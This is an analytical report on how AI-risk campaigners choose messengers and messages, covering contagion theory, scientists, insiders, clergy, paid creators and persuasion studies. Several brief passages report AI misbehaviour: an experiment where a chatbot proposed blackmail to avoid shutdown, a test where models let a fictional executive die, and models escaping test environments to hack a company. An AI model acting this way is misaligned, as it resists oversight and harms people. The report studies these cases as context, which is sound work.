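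The number of sources matters, not how often each one repeats the message, so a pastor who preached about AI every Sunday for a year would still count as one source. In a simple contagion, if each contact has a probability *P* of passing something on, the chance of catching it after *E* contacts is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*E*. At 5% per contact, twenty conversations with the same person give a 64% chance. In a complex contagion, those twenty conversations have no effect until a second person also passes on the message.

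Centola and Macy give four reasons why people might wait for others. Joining a protest is more worthwhile when others have joined. A surprising story is more believable from several people, since a single person might have made it up. Friends who take part make a movement seem legitimate, and excitement builds in a crowd. The second reason applies even to people who are only deciding what to believe. People can pass on the news that a famous scientist is worried about AI after hearing it once, but the claim that AI might kill everyone is strange enough that many people will want to hear it from somebody else as well.

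The theory also casts doubt on recruiting the best-connected people first. Centola argues that prominent people often join a movement after it has taken off, because many of their contacts haven't yet taken up the idea and moving early could damage their reputation. Onlookers then credit them with the takeoff. Less connected people at the edge of a network can be easier to win over, because two or three friends are a larger share of the people they listen to.

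A field trial in Malawi partly supports this. Researchers wanted farmers in 200 villages to adopt pit planting, a way of growing maize in dry soil, and had to choose whom to train first. *Complex Contagions* (Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, 2017) reports that uptake was 56% more likely in villages where a complex-contagion model chose the trainees. In 45% of the comparison villages, the method hadn't spread at all after three years. But people can't check a warning about superintelligence the way a farmer can look at a neighbour's maize.

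Other researchers dispute what the theory implies for networks. Centola and Macy found that ties between distant groups can slow a complex contagion, because a person reached through one such tie has only one source. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) found that such ties speed up the spread in models where people occasionally act after hearing from just one person. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026) still treats whether one exposure is enough to spread a social norm as an open question. The theory gives campaigners a reason to ask who else their audience will hear from, but they would be unwise to give up on famous messengers because of it.

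### Climate Outreach and the plan to copy it

To find messengers, the British charity Climate Outreach groups the public by core values instead of age or income, then studies which messages move each group and whom the group trusts. It gives away the results, along with training. Its main study, Britain Talks Climate, divides the population into seven segments, including Progressive Activists and Backbone Conservatives. The charity developed the segments with the pollster YouGov, the European Climate Foundation and More in Common, a group that studies social division.

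*Communicating about climate change using audience segmentation*, a consultant's summary, reports that a message about protecting nature raised support for ending deforestation from 77% to 84%, and support for fully renewable power from 59% to 70%. It also reports that the broadcaster David Attenborough was the most trusted messenger on climate by some margin. This counts against the idea that people trust neighbours most, although a survey that asks people whom they trust on climate change may simply lead them to think of somebody famous.

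Climate Outreach has since warned against relying too much on trusted messengers. Its *Beyond ‘trusted messengers’* (2024) argues that earning enough trust takes more than finding the right messenger or influencer, and that communicators should learn how people gain and lose trust. The charity also found that crises in health, politics and the economy keep shifting the public's priorities, so the research has to be repeated over time.

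Ben Matthews, who co-founded a digital marketing agency for nonprofits, has proposed doing the same for AI. The project, Common Signals, would start by surveying about 2,000 American adults to learn which messages and messengers change how each group understands AI. It would take no position, so that people worried about extinction and people worried about present-day harms could both use the results. Matthews asked for up to $58,000, or $12,000 for a stripped-down version. By August 2026 nobody had offered money through the project's funding page.

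The pilot would also be rather small for its purpose. If it used seven segments and four messages, and each person saw one message, about 71 people in each segment would see each message. Two messages would then have to differ by around 16 percentage points within a segment for the difference to clearly exceed chance. By comparison, the nature message moved opinion on climate by 7 and 11 points. Matthews says a result showing no differences would be worth publishing, but with a sample this size it would be hard to tell whether the messages really had the same effect or the pilot had missed a difference.

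### Scientists

AI campaigns have relied most on scientists, above all Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and won a Nobel Prize the following year. He and Bengio both signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which made the subject respectable enough for ministers and newspapers to discuss. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* still opens with the headline that "top experts" put the extinction risk from AI on a par with nuclear war. If this refers to the 2023 statement, it goes a little too far, because the signatories said that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside nuclear war, not that the two risks are equally large.

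When a campaign cites a scientist, its opponents can find another who disagrees, and a layperson can't tell who is right by checking credentials. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun, who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance at 99%.

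Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and found two broad outlooks. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw it as a future agent that people might be unable to control. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, and each side in a public argument can accurately cite a large share of experts.

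The least worried experts were also the least familiar with safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Campaigners could conclude that many sceptics are unworried because they haven't met the main arguments, though sceptics may also have read little about the subject because they already found it silly. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

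How a scientist describes the disagreement among experts probably matters more to a campaign than whether there is any. A scientist who tells an audience that colleagues disagree, and explains why the risk is still worth acting on, stands to lose less credibility when Yann LeCun disputes the risk on the next programme.

### Company insiders

People who work on frontier AI have expertise that few outsiders can match, and when they warn about its risks, they seem to be arguing against their own interests. This helps counter the suspicion that talk of extinction is a way to advertise how powerful a company's products are.

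On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Signing a public letter about one's own industry is the kind of risky act that Centola and Macy had in mind. Each signature makes the next one safer, because an employer can retaliate against one dissenter much more easily than against a thousand.

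Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, and by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called OpenAI's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (October 2026) in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

These warnings seem to have led to more than most others did, including the surge in sign-ups to PauseAI UK and the company leaders' own calls for a slowdown. It is hard to tell how much of this the insiders caused, because Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction and alarming reports about AI agents came out in the same weeks. Hubinger hadn't resigned, so insiders don't have to leave their jobs to be heard.

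Someone who resigns from an AI company has given up a large salary, which is good evidence of sincerity, but will know less each month about what the company is doing. Those who stay keep that knowledge, but they have to explain why they go on building something they consider so dangerous.

Lawmakers have begun to listen to AI company staff. Democratic Intelligence's *AI* advertised an invitation-only conference at the Palace of Westminster on 20 November 2026 about the voice of workers inside frontier AI companies. Baroness Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, agreed to host it, and the organisers offered 100 places to policymakers, company staff and others.

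### Clergy

In May 2025 two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote an open letter to President Trump. Both had standing with him, because Moore had served on the evangelical board of his first campaign and Rodriguez had spoken at his first inauguration. They supported tools that cure diseases but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", as quoted in Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. They suggested that Trump convene an ethics council.

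The pastors worded their letter to appeal to Trump. They wrote that he led the world by "Divine Providence" and that America must win the AI race, though not at any cost. This probably made the White House more receptive, but the pastors also conceded the point on which campaigners for a pause most needed help, because a country that must win the race can't easily agree to pause.

Other projects try to reach congregations. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, works with AI and Faith, a network that brings religious thinkers into debates about technology. The institute's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) describes a pilot in evangelical churches in Southern California and in mosques around San Francisco and Seattle. The partners planned to teach pastors and imams how AI works and where it might go wrong, and to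 give them discussion guides and short videos. They then planned to show congregations how to comment on proposed policies. This is similar to the training that Climate Outreach provides, but without Climate Outreach's research into what persuades each group. The institute's project page lists the project's aims but not the number of congregations reached.

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, convenes a second American effort that asks less of its members. A draft web page for *Faith Leaders for Secure AI* offers pastors a handbook with sermon ideas, an eight-week course for small groups and a five-minute monthly digest. Pastors can join without making a public statement. The group tells them they don't need to understand the technology, only to be able to speak from their own beliefs. It scheduled its first online gathering for 23 June 2026.

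Letting pastors join privately will make the coalition bigger, but private members won't pass its message on to others. The coalition's eight-week course may be its most useful offering, because a dozen people who discuss AI together every week become sources of information for one another, which a sermon can't achieve.

The Catholic Church has the widest reach of any of these messengers. Within weeks of his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV spoke of defending "human dignity, justice and labor" in a new industrial revolution, as Perrigo reports. A Vatican document published that January had warned that people might make an idol of AI. Leo later issued an encyclical (a formal letter to the whole Church) on AI. An encyclical works a little like Lazarsfeld's two steps, since few Catholics will read one but many more will hear a priest talk about it. What they hear will depend on the priest,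 who may well find it easier to preach about the dignity of work than about losing control of superintelligence.

### Signatories from left and right

A voter who trusts the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon is unlikely to trust Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. In October 2025 both signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists Prince Harry, five Nobel laureates and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, among the other signatories. The Future of Life Institute, which funds Transformer's publisher, organised the statement.

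Most people can find at least one name they respect on a list like this, and its range makes the demand harder to dismiss as a trick by the other party. Network research offers some support for this idea. Guilbeault and colleagues report that people were more likely to join Facebook when their invitations came from friends in separate social circles. But those people knew all the friends who invited them. Someone who admires Bannon and dislikes Rice has only one trusted source on the list, and may trust Bannon a little less for appearing beside her.

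The institute released the statement with a poll in which 30% of American adults said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and another 34% wanted proof of safety and control first. The signatures didn't visibly change policy. Transformer noted that the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had recently dismissed existential risk from AI. The statement did help establish a coalition that could meet again, and many of the same people signed a longer text five months later.

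That text was the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which participants discussed in New Orleans on 26–28 January. In a preamble to the agenda, Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026) described a choice between replacing people with machines and a path that a broad coalition could support. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, says the declaration has 33 principles under five themes, including keeping humans in charge and avoiding concentrations of power. It would deny AI systems legal personhood, require labels telling people when they are dealing with a bot, and make executives criminally liable for some of the worst harms.

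The organisations that signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) may matter more than the celebrities who did, because the organisations have members. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the protest group PauseAI. The list of demands was long enough to give each group something it wanted, though the signatories disagree about much else.

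In the institute's polling, 83% of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. That statement is hard to disagree with, so the result is weak evidence of support for any particular law. Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026) reports that millions of people backed a similar demand in September, which is weak evidence for the same reason.

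The Future of Life Institute is involved in much of this work. It organised the superintelligence statement and funds both PauseAI and the clergy training in California and Washington state. Its representatives also sent the evangelical letter to journalists. This does not mean that it told people as different as Bannon and Rice what to think. But a complex contagion depends on sources that seem independent, and a sceptic who discovers the connection may count a pastor, an actor and a volunteer as one source instead of three.

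### Neighbours

The messengers closest to Lazarsfeld's opinion leaders are volunteers who talk to people they know. Humans in Control, an American group that Vael Gates founded in January 2026, wants to train many of them. Before that, Gates interviewed roughly 100 AI researchers about risk, and Field used some of the transcripts to write the survey questions. In August Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as the group's director because he had much more experience of building a mass organisation.

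Humans in Control uses what organisers call a snowflake model. Paid staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit and lead their own teams, so the group can grow without hiring someone for every town. It particularly wants to recruit students, parents and people in smaller cities and rural areas. Volunteers give presentations on jobs, scams and child safety as well as the possibility of losing control of AI. The group is concentrating on states that vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries, where volunteers can question candidates who haven't settled their positions. It hopes that whoever wins the presidency will take executive action in early 2029. In the longer term, it wants a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people can't control.

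By August the group had formed some teams and given presentations in several states, and it was planning a national day of presentations for 14 November. It says it is too early to judge the results, and the important questions are whether volunteers stay, take on real responsibility and build teams that can run without staff.

PauseAI says much the same about its own members, whom it considers trusted messengers in their communities. It calls local organising "the heart and soul" of its movement. If this is right, the two strategies partly overlap, because the same people protest and talk to their neighbours about AI. But the claim is true only of members whose listeners know them as more than campaigners, for example as a nurse or a football coach.

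PauseAI UK aims to have 20 volunteers in each parliamentary constituency, and how many residents know several of them depends heavily on whether the volunteers belong to the same groups. Suppose a constituency has 100,000 residents and each volunteer knows 150 of them, scattered at random. Almost 3,000 people then know at least one volunteer, but only about 42 know two or more. Now suppose there are five volunteers in each of four churches or clubs, and each group has 150 members who all know one another. Only 580 other people then know a volunteer, but each of them knows five.

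Real friendships fall between these cases. Scattered volunteers are better for spreading news and for getting emails to an MP from all over a constituency. But if people need to hear from several friends before they give up an evening for a cause, PauseAI UK would do better to recruit a second member of one choir than the first member of another.

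## What happens when online creators carry the warning?

Since 2025, campaigners have been paying to reach the audiences of popular online creators. A volunteer who talks to her choir reaches a few dozen people who know her, while a popular YouTube channel can reach a million strangers, many of whom have watched the presenter for years and feel as if they know him.

### From funder to audience

The simplest arrangement is a sponsored episode. A funder pays for a video on its subject, the creator presents it in the channel's usual style, and YouTube shows it to people who already follow the channel. ControlAI's deal with SciShow worked this way. Neither side has to commit to more than one video.

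The Future of Life Institute launched a "digital media accelerator" in 2025 and had funded 30 projects by April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. On the application form, the institute said it planned to spend $100,000 a month. If it had spent at that rate for a year, the average grant would have been $40,000, which could pay one person to make videos for several months.

The Frame Fellowship, which organised the Berkeley gathering, supports creators and tries to change what they talk about. About a dozen experienced creators, including former climate activists and a recent arrival from BookTok, the part of TikTok devoted to books, took part for eight weeks. During that time, 60% of what they published had to be about AI's effects on society. Workplace automation counted, so a fellow could fill the quota without mentioning extinction.

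One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts on TikTok as JatGPT, mostly about work. She told the paper that about 70% of her audience are women and that many viewers are in East Africa or the African diaspora. Few of them would come across a lecture on superintelligence. They trust Oganah on careers, though, so they may take her more seriously on automation than on human extinction. The fellowship's value also depends on what its members post after the eight weeks end.

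Most creators whom campaigners approach already cover science or AI. They include the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers, and Catherine Goetze, who gives tips on using AI. These creators are a sensible choice because their viewers chose to hear about such subjects. But the campaigns therefore spend much of their money reaching people who were fairly likely to hear about AI risk anyway.

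### Team Human

A creator can also sign a pledge and ask followers to do the same. The Center for AI Safety, which released the 2023 statement on extinction, announced a campaign of this kind, Team Human, in its newsletter in October 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, described it as a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down.

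According to Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, people who sign the campaign's two-sentence pledge agree that AI "is moving faster than our ability to control it" and call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The campaign's longer plan would have governments track specialised chips the way they track the ingredients of nuclear weapons, and set up a watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also backs the ban in the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A creator who signs the pledge hasn't necessarily endorsed the longer plan.

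Team Human advertises creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them. Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer who makes science videos, has 83.1 million, more than a quarter of the total. Kurzgesagt, an animated science channel, has 25.6 million, and the family entertainer Rebecca Zamolo has 23.3 million. Anyone who subscribes to both Rober and Kurzgesagt is counted twice, so the number of separate people must be smaller. Many of them are probably children, since the list includes channels devoted to video games and family challenges.

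Overlapping audiences may help the campaign if belief in AI risk spreads as a complex contagion, meaning that people tend to adopt it only after hearing it from several others. A teenager who follows three of the creators hears the warning from three people, though all three are responding to the same invitation.

The creators gave different reasons for signing. The maker of Joseph's Machines, a channel about elaborate contraptions, cited AI models that had escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked a real company. Lindsay Nikole, who makes videos about animals, wanted to protect the environment and worried about critical thinking and creativity. Jenny Hoyos wanted to fight misinformation. Only the first reason has much to do with losing control of AI, although all three creators signed the same demand.

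It is unclear how many members of the public have signed. If one subscriber in a thousand did, there would be 300,000 signatures. If half of those were American, each of the 435 House districts would have about 345, enough for a congressional office to notice. Team Human asks for a postcode so it can send each signature to the right representative, and the Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn. A total for each district would be a much better measure of the campaign than Mark Rober's subscriber count.

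### What a view is worth

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports how many people watched several videos about AI risk, though the figure for the last one comes from its maker.

| Video | Views |
|---|---|
| All videos on ControlAI's own channel, 2025 and 2026 | Just over 8,000 |
| One YouTube collaboration that ControlAI paid for, 2025 | 1.6 million |
| SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored | 1.8 million |
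| Trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat | 5.8 million |
| A video about an AI experiment on the channel Species | 10 million |

The SciShow episode alone had about 225 times as many views as everything on ControlAI's own channel, so sponsorship clearly works as a way of getting seen. But without the sponsorship, SciShow would have published something else, and its regular viewers would have watched that. ControlAI paid to change the subject for an existing audience, so the 1.8 million views are better evidence of SciShow's popularity than of interest in AI risk.

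A view also doesn't show that someone changed their mind, much less that they did anything a politician would notice. Suppose that half of the 1.8 million viewers watched long enough to follow the argument, that one in 50 of those became much more worried, and that one in 50 of the newly worried wrote to a lawmaker. The episode would have produced 18,000 worried people and 360 letters. If half the letters came from Americans, there would be fewer than one for every two House districts. These rates are invented, and doubling the last two would quadruple the number of letters. Nobody can work out the real number from a view count, so a funder that wants to know what its money achieves should at least count how many viewers click through and write.

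The invented rates also leave out a possible benefit. Some viewers who do nothing at the time will hear the same warning later from a colleague or on the news, and may find it less outlandish because they have heard it before. This effect would be very hard to measure, and it is also an easy excuse for a video that achieved nothing.

### "Blackmail" and "murder"

The video with 10 million views in the table is by Drew Spartz, whose channel, Species, has more than 300,000 subscribers. It is about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail buried in Anthropic's research paper, and views rose sharply.

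The detail was probably a test in which AI models working for a fictional company could cancel an emergency alert and leave a trapped executive to die. Many of the models did so, but no real person was involved, and Anthropic itself called the set-up extremely contrived. The word "murder" had some basis in the paper, but it emphasized the most artificial part of the research.

We can't be sure that the new title caused the success, because Spartz changed only one video, once, and YouTube sometimes starts recommending an old video for reasons its maker never learns. But the more frightening word probably helped, and other creators will draw the same conclusion. ControlAI has backed videos with sensational titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

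Sensational titles do most of their harm among people who don't click. If one in 20 people who saw the "murder" title had watched the video, YouTube would have displayed the title about 200 million times, and 190 million of those displays would not have led to a view. Spartz could explain to viewers that the executive was fictional, but people who scrolled past saw only the title. Some will have come away with a vague idea that an AI murdered somebody, and others will have dismissed the whole subject as clickbait.

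Spartz has since moved from industry news to stories, including some about how superhuman AI could take over the world. Spartz said that telling stories about disaster evokes "the most primal caveman emotion". A story needs a particular sequence of events, and each added event makes the danger easier to picture but the whole sequence less likely. A viewer who finds one step ridiculous may dismiss the risk too, even though the general worry about losing control of AI doesn't depend on that step.

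Some of the videos that the campaigns pay for explain how researchers measure the speed of AI progress, or show existing systems behaving in unexpected ways. These probably get fewer clicks than videos about catastrophe, but their viewers won't have to unlearn anything when they read the research.

### Hank Green's opinion

Sponsors want creators because audiences trust them, and that trust depends partly on creators seeming to say what they think. So it matters that Hank Green, whose channel accepted money from ControlAI, leans towards thinking fears of extinction are silly.

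Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he took all the points of view seriously and wanted his audience to hear a range of them. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI companies' hype, with Senator Bernie Sanders, and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would wipe out humanity.

This is a respectable position for a science presenter, and it shows that ControlAI didn't buy his opinion. It also means ControlAI got less from the episode than the view count suggests. Viewers who took the episode as a sign that Green was personally worried were mistaken, and those who later read his statement may wonder why he agreed to make the case. A slightly smaller channel whose presenter was worried before being offered money would have given ControlAI more credibility.

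Some of the audience objected to the sponsor. One critic made a rebuttal video saying the episode's message was industry propaganda, meant to distract people from problems like disinformation. The charge is strange, because ControlAI wants to stop the industry from building superintelligence, but the suspicion is natural for a viewer who has never heard of the group and notices that it sponsored the episode.

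Green's standing with his fans then suffered for a different reason. In August 2026 he apologised for his use of AI after fans accused him of producing videos with it, and said he would make less content, according to Rogelberg (2026), a reporter at Fortune. Scientific American traced the suspicion to a phrase in one video, "I appreciate the pushback", which sounded to some viewers like a chatbot. A chatbot hadn't written it, but Green was troubled by how much he had come to rely on AI at an earlier stage of his work.

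The row had nothing to do with ControlAI. But it shows how closely fans listen for words that aren't the presenter's own, and they could react the same way to a sponsor's talking points. A campaign that relies on a creator's reputation also takes on risks it can't control. For example, the creator who presents its warning about AI may later apologise for using AI too much.

### Disclosure

Viewers can take a payment into account only if they know about it. Google's *Watching videos with paid product placements, sponsorships and endorsements* explains that YouTube displays a notice at the start of a video when the creator reports a paid promotion, so the system depends on the creator's honesty. The notice is also general and could refer to a mattress company or to a group seeking an international treaty. For viewers to understand the sponsor's motives, the creator has to name the sponsor and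 say what it wants.

These rules apply less clearly to grants and fellowships than to sponsored episodes. Google counts commercial relationships "that might have influenced the content", and requiring a creator to spend 60% of their output on a subject plainly influences content. But a creator could argue that support from a nonprofit isn't commercial, or that the money paid for the channel rather than any one video. The simplest solution would be for campaigns to require every creator they fund to name them in every video the funding helped to produce. This might drive away a few viewers, but far fewer than if a journalist revealed the funding later.

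Politics offers many examples of worse practice. *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) describes an opaque industry worth millions of dollars behind posts that look like spontaneous opinion. In Kentucky, several creators published oddly similar messages in favour of one Senate candidate. California's Fair Political Practices Commission investigated posts by influencers who hadn't disclosed payments from Tom Steyer's campaign for governor, then closed the case without fines. A creator who hides a political payment evidently runs little risk of punishment.

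### The industry's own creators

AI companies and their allies also pay for messages that favour them. In October 2025 Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported the creation of Build American AI, an offshoot of the pro-industry super PAC Leading the Future. The group was set up to run advertisements supporting federal regulation of AI instead of state laws. As a nonprofit, it doesn't have to disclose its donors.

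The most detailed evidence about industry-friendly creators is Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an investigation from November 2026. It found more than 80 influencers on X who had likely been paid over more than a year to promote a series of articles about AI. The articles attacked "AI doomers", accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being "woke", or defended the sale of Nvidia's chips to China. Most of the posts gave no sign of being paid for, but one was labeled as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI.

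The investigation inferred the payments from the links. Each link briefly sent the reader through another web address, which contained a code for the influencer and the campaign, before opening the article. That address appeared to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing firm whose 2023 terms promised creators a fee for each click, sign-up or donation it tracked. The investigation found at least two dozen AI campaigns that used this system. Some of the articles were probably paid for as well, since editors at one site, Trending Politics, had filed four of its five promoted pieces as sponsored.

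This is good evidence that the posts belonged to organised campaigns, but weaker evidence about who was behind them. Posts that help Nvidia could come from Nvidia, an ally or a political group that likes its policy, and Urban Legend declined to comment. Three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI, so the firm may have had clients on both sides. Model Republic isn't neutral, because it has ties to the Midas Project, a watchdog group that often criticises AI companies. Radauskas (2026) covered the findings for the news site Cybernews in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, and the article's summary said the influencers had "allegedly" promoted the sales.

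Paying creators per click gives them a stronger reason to exaggerate than a flat fee does, because a more alarming post earns them more. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute could remove this extra incentive by paying a flat fee. But creators also earn advertising money from views, so they would still have some reason to exaggerate, for example by putting "murder" in the title.

OpenAI also pays influencers to promote ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying influencers to convince you to use ChatGPT*. This is ordinary product advertising and needn't involve any argument about regulation. But a creator who hopes for another contract from OpenAI has a reason to turn down a video about how its products might kill everyone. Creators who make videos about using AI are among those campaigners most want to recruit, and they can also get money from AI companies most easily.

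## Which messages and which messengers have been shown to persuade?

To learn whether a warning persuaded people, campaigners have to compare what people think with and without it, or at least before and after it, because a view count only shows how many people it reached. Several researchers and campaigners have made such comparisons for AI risk. Most varied the frame, the aspect of the issue that a message puts first, and very few looked at who was speaking.

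### Jobs, children and extinction

In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations tested messages about AI. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

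Respondents compared the messages using a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. This stops people from rating every message as compelling. A typical person saw each message about three times, and the whole sample saw each one about 3,500 times. In its simplest form, a message's score is the number of times people picked it as most compelling, minus the number of times they picked it as least compelling, divided by the number of times they saw it.

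Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also scored very well, and their scores varied less than those on any other theme, so the exact wording seems to matter less there. Weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle and existential risk scored lowest. One message, about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real, lowered the average for the mental health theme. With three messages per theme, a single bad one can have that effect, and the same could have happened to existential risk.

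The paper's abstract puts existential risk last "across all demographics". *Messages, frames and messengers*, an early proposal for what became Common Signals, repeated the claim. Existential risk did slightly better in the detailed results, where it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

The scores are also relative. People pick one best and one worst message in every question, so some messages have to score below zero even if all 18 would move people to act. If a message about jobs would get 12% of people to sign a petition and a message about extinction would get 10%, most people might still prefer the jobs message whenever they saw the two together, despite the small difference. The survey had no control group that saw no messages, and it didn't give anyone a real petition to sign.

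Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who were testing a strategy they favoured. Seismic had already surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries that June and picked out jobs and children as promising themes. People who already think extinction is a weak theme may unintentionally write weak messages about it. The test also came before the events of 2026, when AI models broke out of test environments and company researchers warned publicly of extinction. Nobody appears to have repeated the test since.

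The two winning themes probably still appeal to people. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026. In it, 58% expected AI to have a negative effect on jobs over the next ten years, 61% expected it to harm children's safety online, and 69% expected it to harm privacy, which was not among Seismic's six themes. The survey had no question about extinction.

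Jobs may be a worse campaign theme than the score suggests. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they often thought it was up to them to retrain. A warning about AI could therefore persuade someone to sign up for a course without leading them to contact a politician.

### Reading about catastrophe

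A frame can change minds even when it ranks last against other frames. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three randomised experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they all sounded alike.

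People who read about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing it than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, ratings rose by 0.31 points, which could have been chance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests. These effects are small, but they came from five headlines, and random assignment makes it likely that the headlines caused them.

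Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, as many critics of the campaigns believe. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

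This result is good news for campaigners who want to talk about both existential risk and present-day harms, but the headline experiment tested only whether individual readers were distracted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that existential risk could still draw funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from present-day harms, which the experiment can't rule out.

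Longer texts also have some effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. Afterwards the readers took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The first change is very unlikely to be chance, since the data were about 147,000 times as probable if opinions had changed as if they hadn't. That ratio measures the strength of the evidence for a change, and the change itself could still be small.

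The result was inconclusive on loss of human control, the subject closest to the campaigners' main worry. The researchers asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to detect. They also asked different questions about safety testing, so part of the change there may come from the questions. The result on society is more reliable because they asked the same question both times.

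In the main experiment, another 718 people read neutral articles about AI, either with or without language that treats a system like a person. One version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to what readers believed straight afterwards, so campaigners may not need to argue about it as much.

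Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a much more dramatic result from a small pilot. Wilson, who advocates a mass movement on AI risk, gave 100 people one of four short texts each about it, and 79% said they had become more concerned. But the five possible answers were less concern, no change and three degrees of more concern, so someone answering at random would have reported more concern 60% of the time. Twenty participants were Wilson's friends and family, and there was no control group. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest and an explanation of how AI might pursue goals too literally scored lowest, though with 25 readers for each text the differences could easily be chance.

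### An evening at Harvard

A talk gives people far more time to follow an argument than a headline does. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then interviewed him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people at the start and end of the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or something similarly severe and permanent, if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

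Among the 89 people whose two answers Kestin and Soares could match, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The median rose more because people chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each range as its midpoint. The median is the middle person's answer, so it can only move from one midpoint to another. It can rise by 20 points when a few people near the middle move from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

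People who knew less about the subject moved more.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

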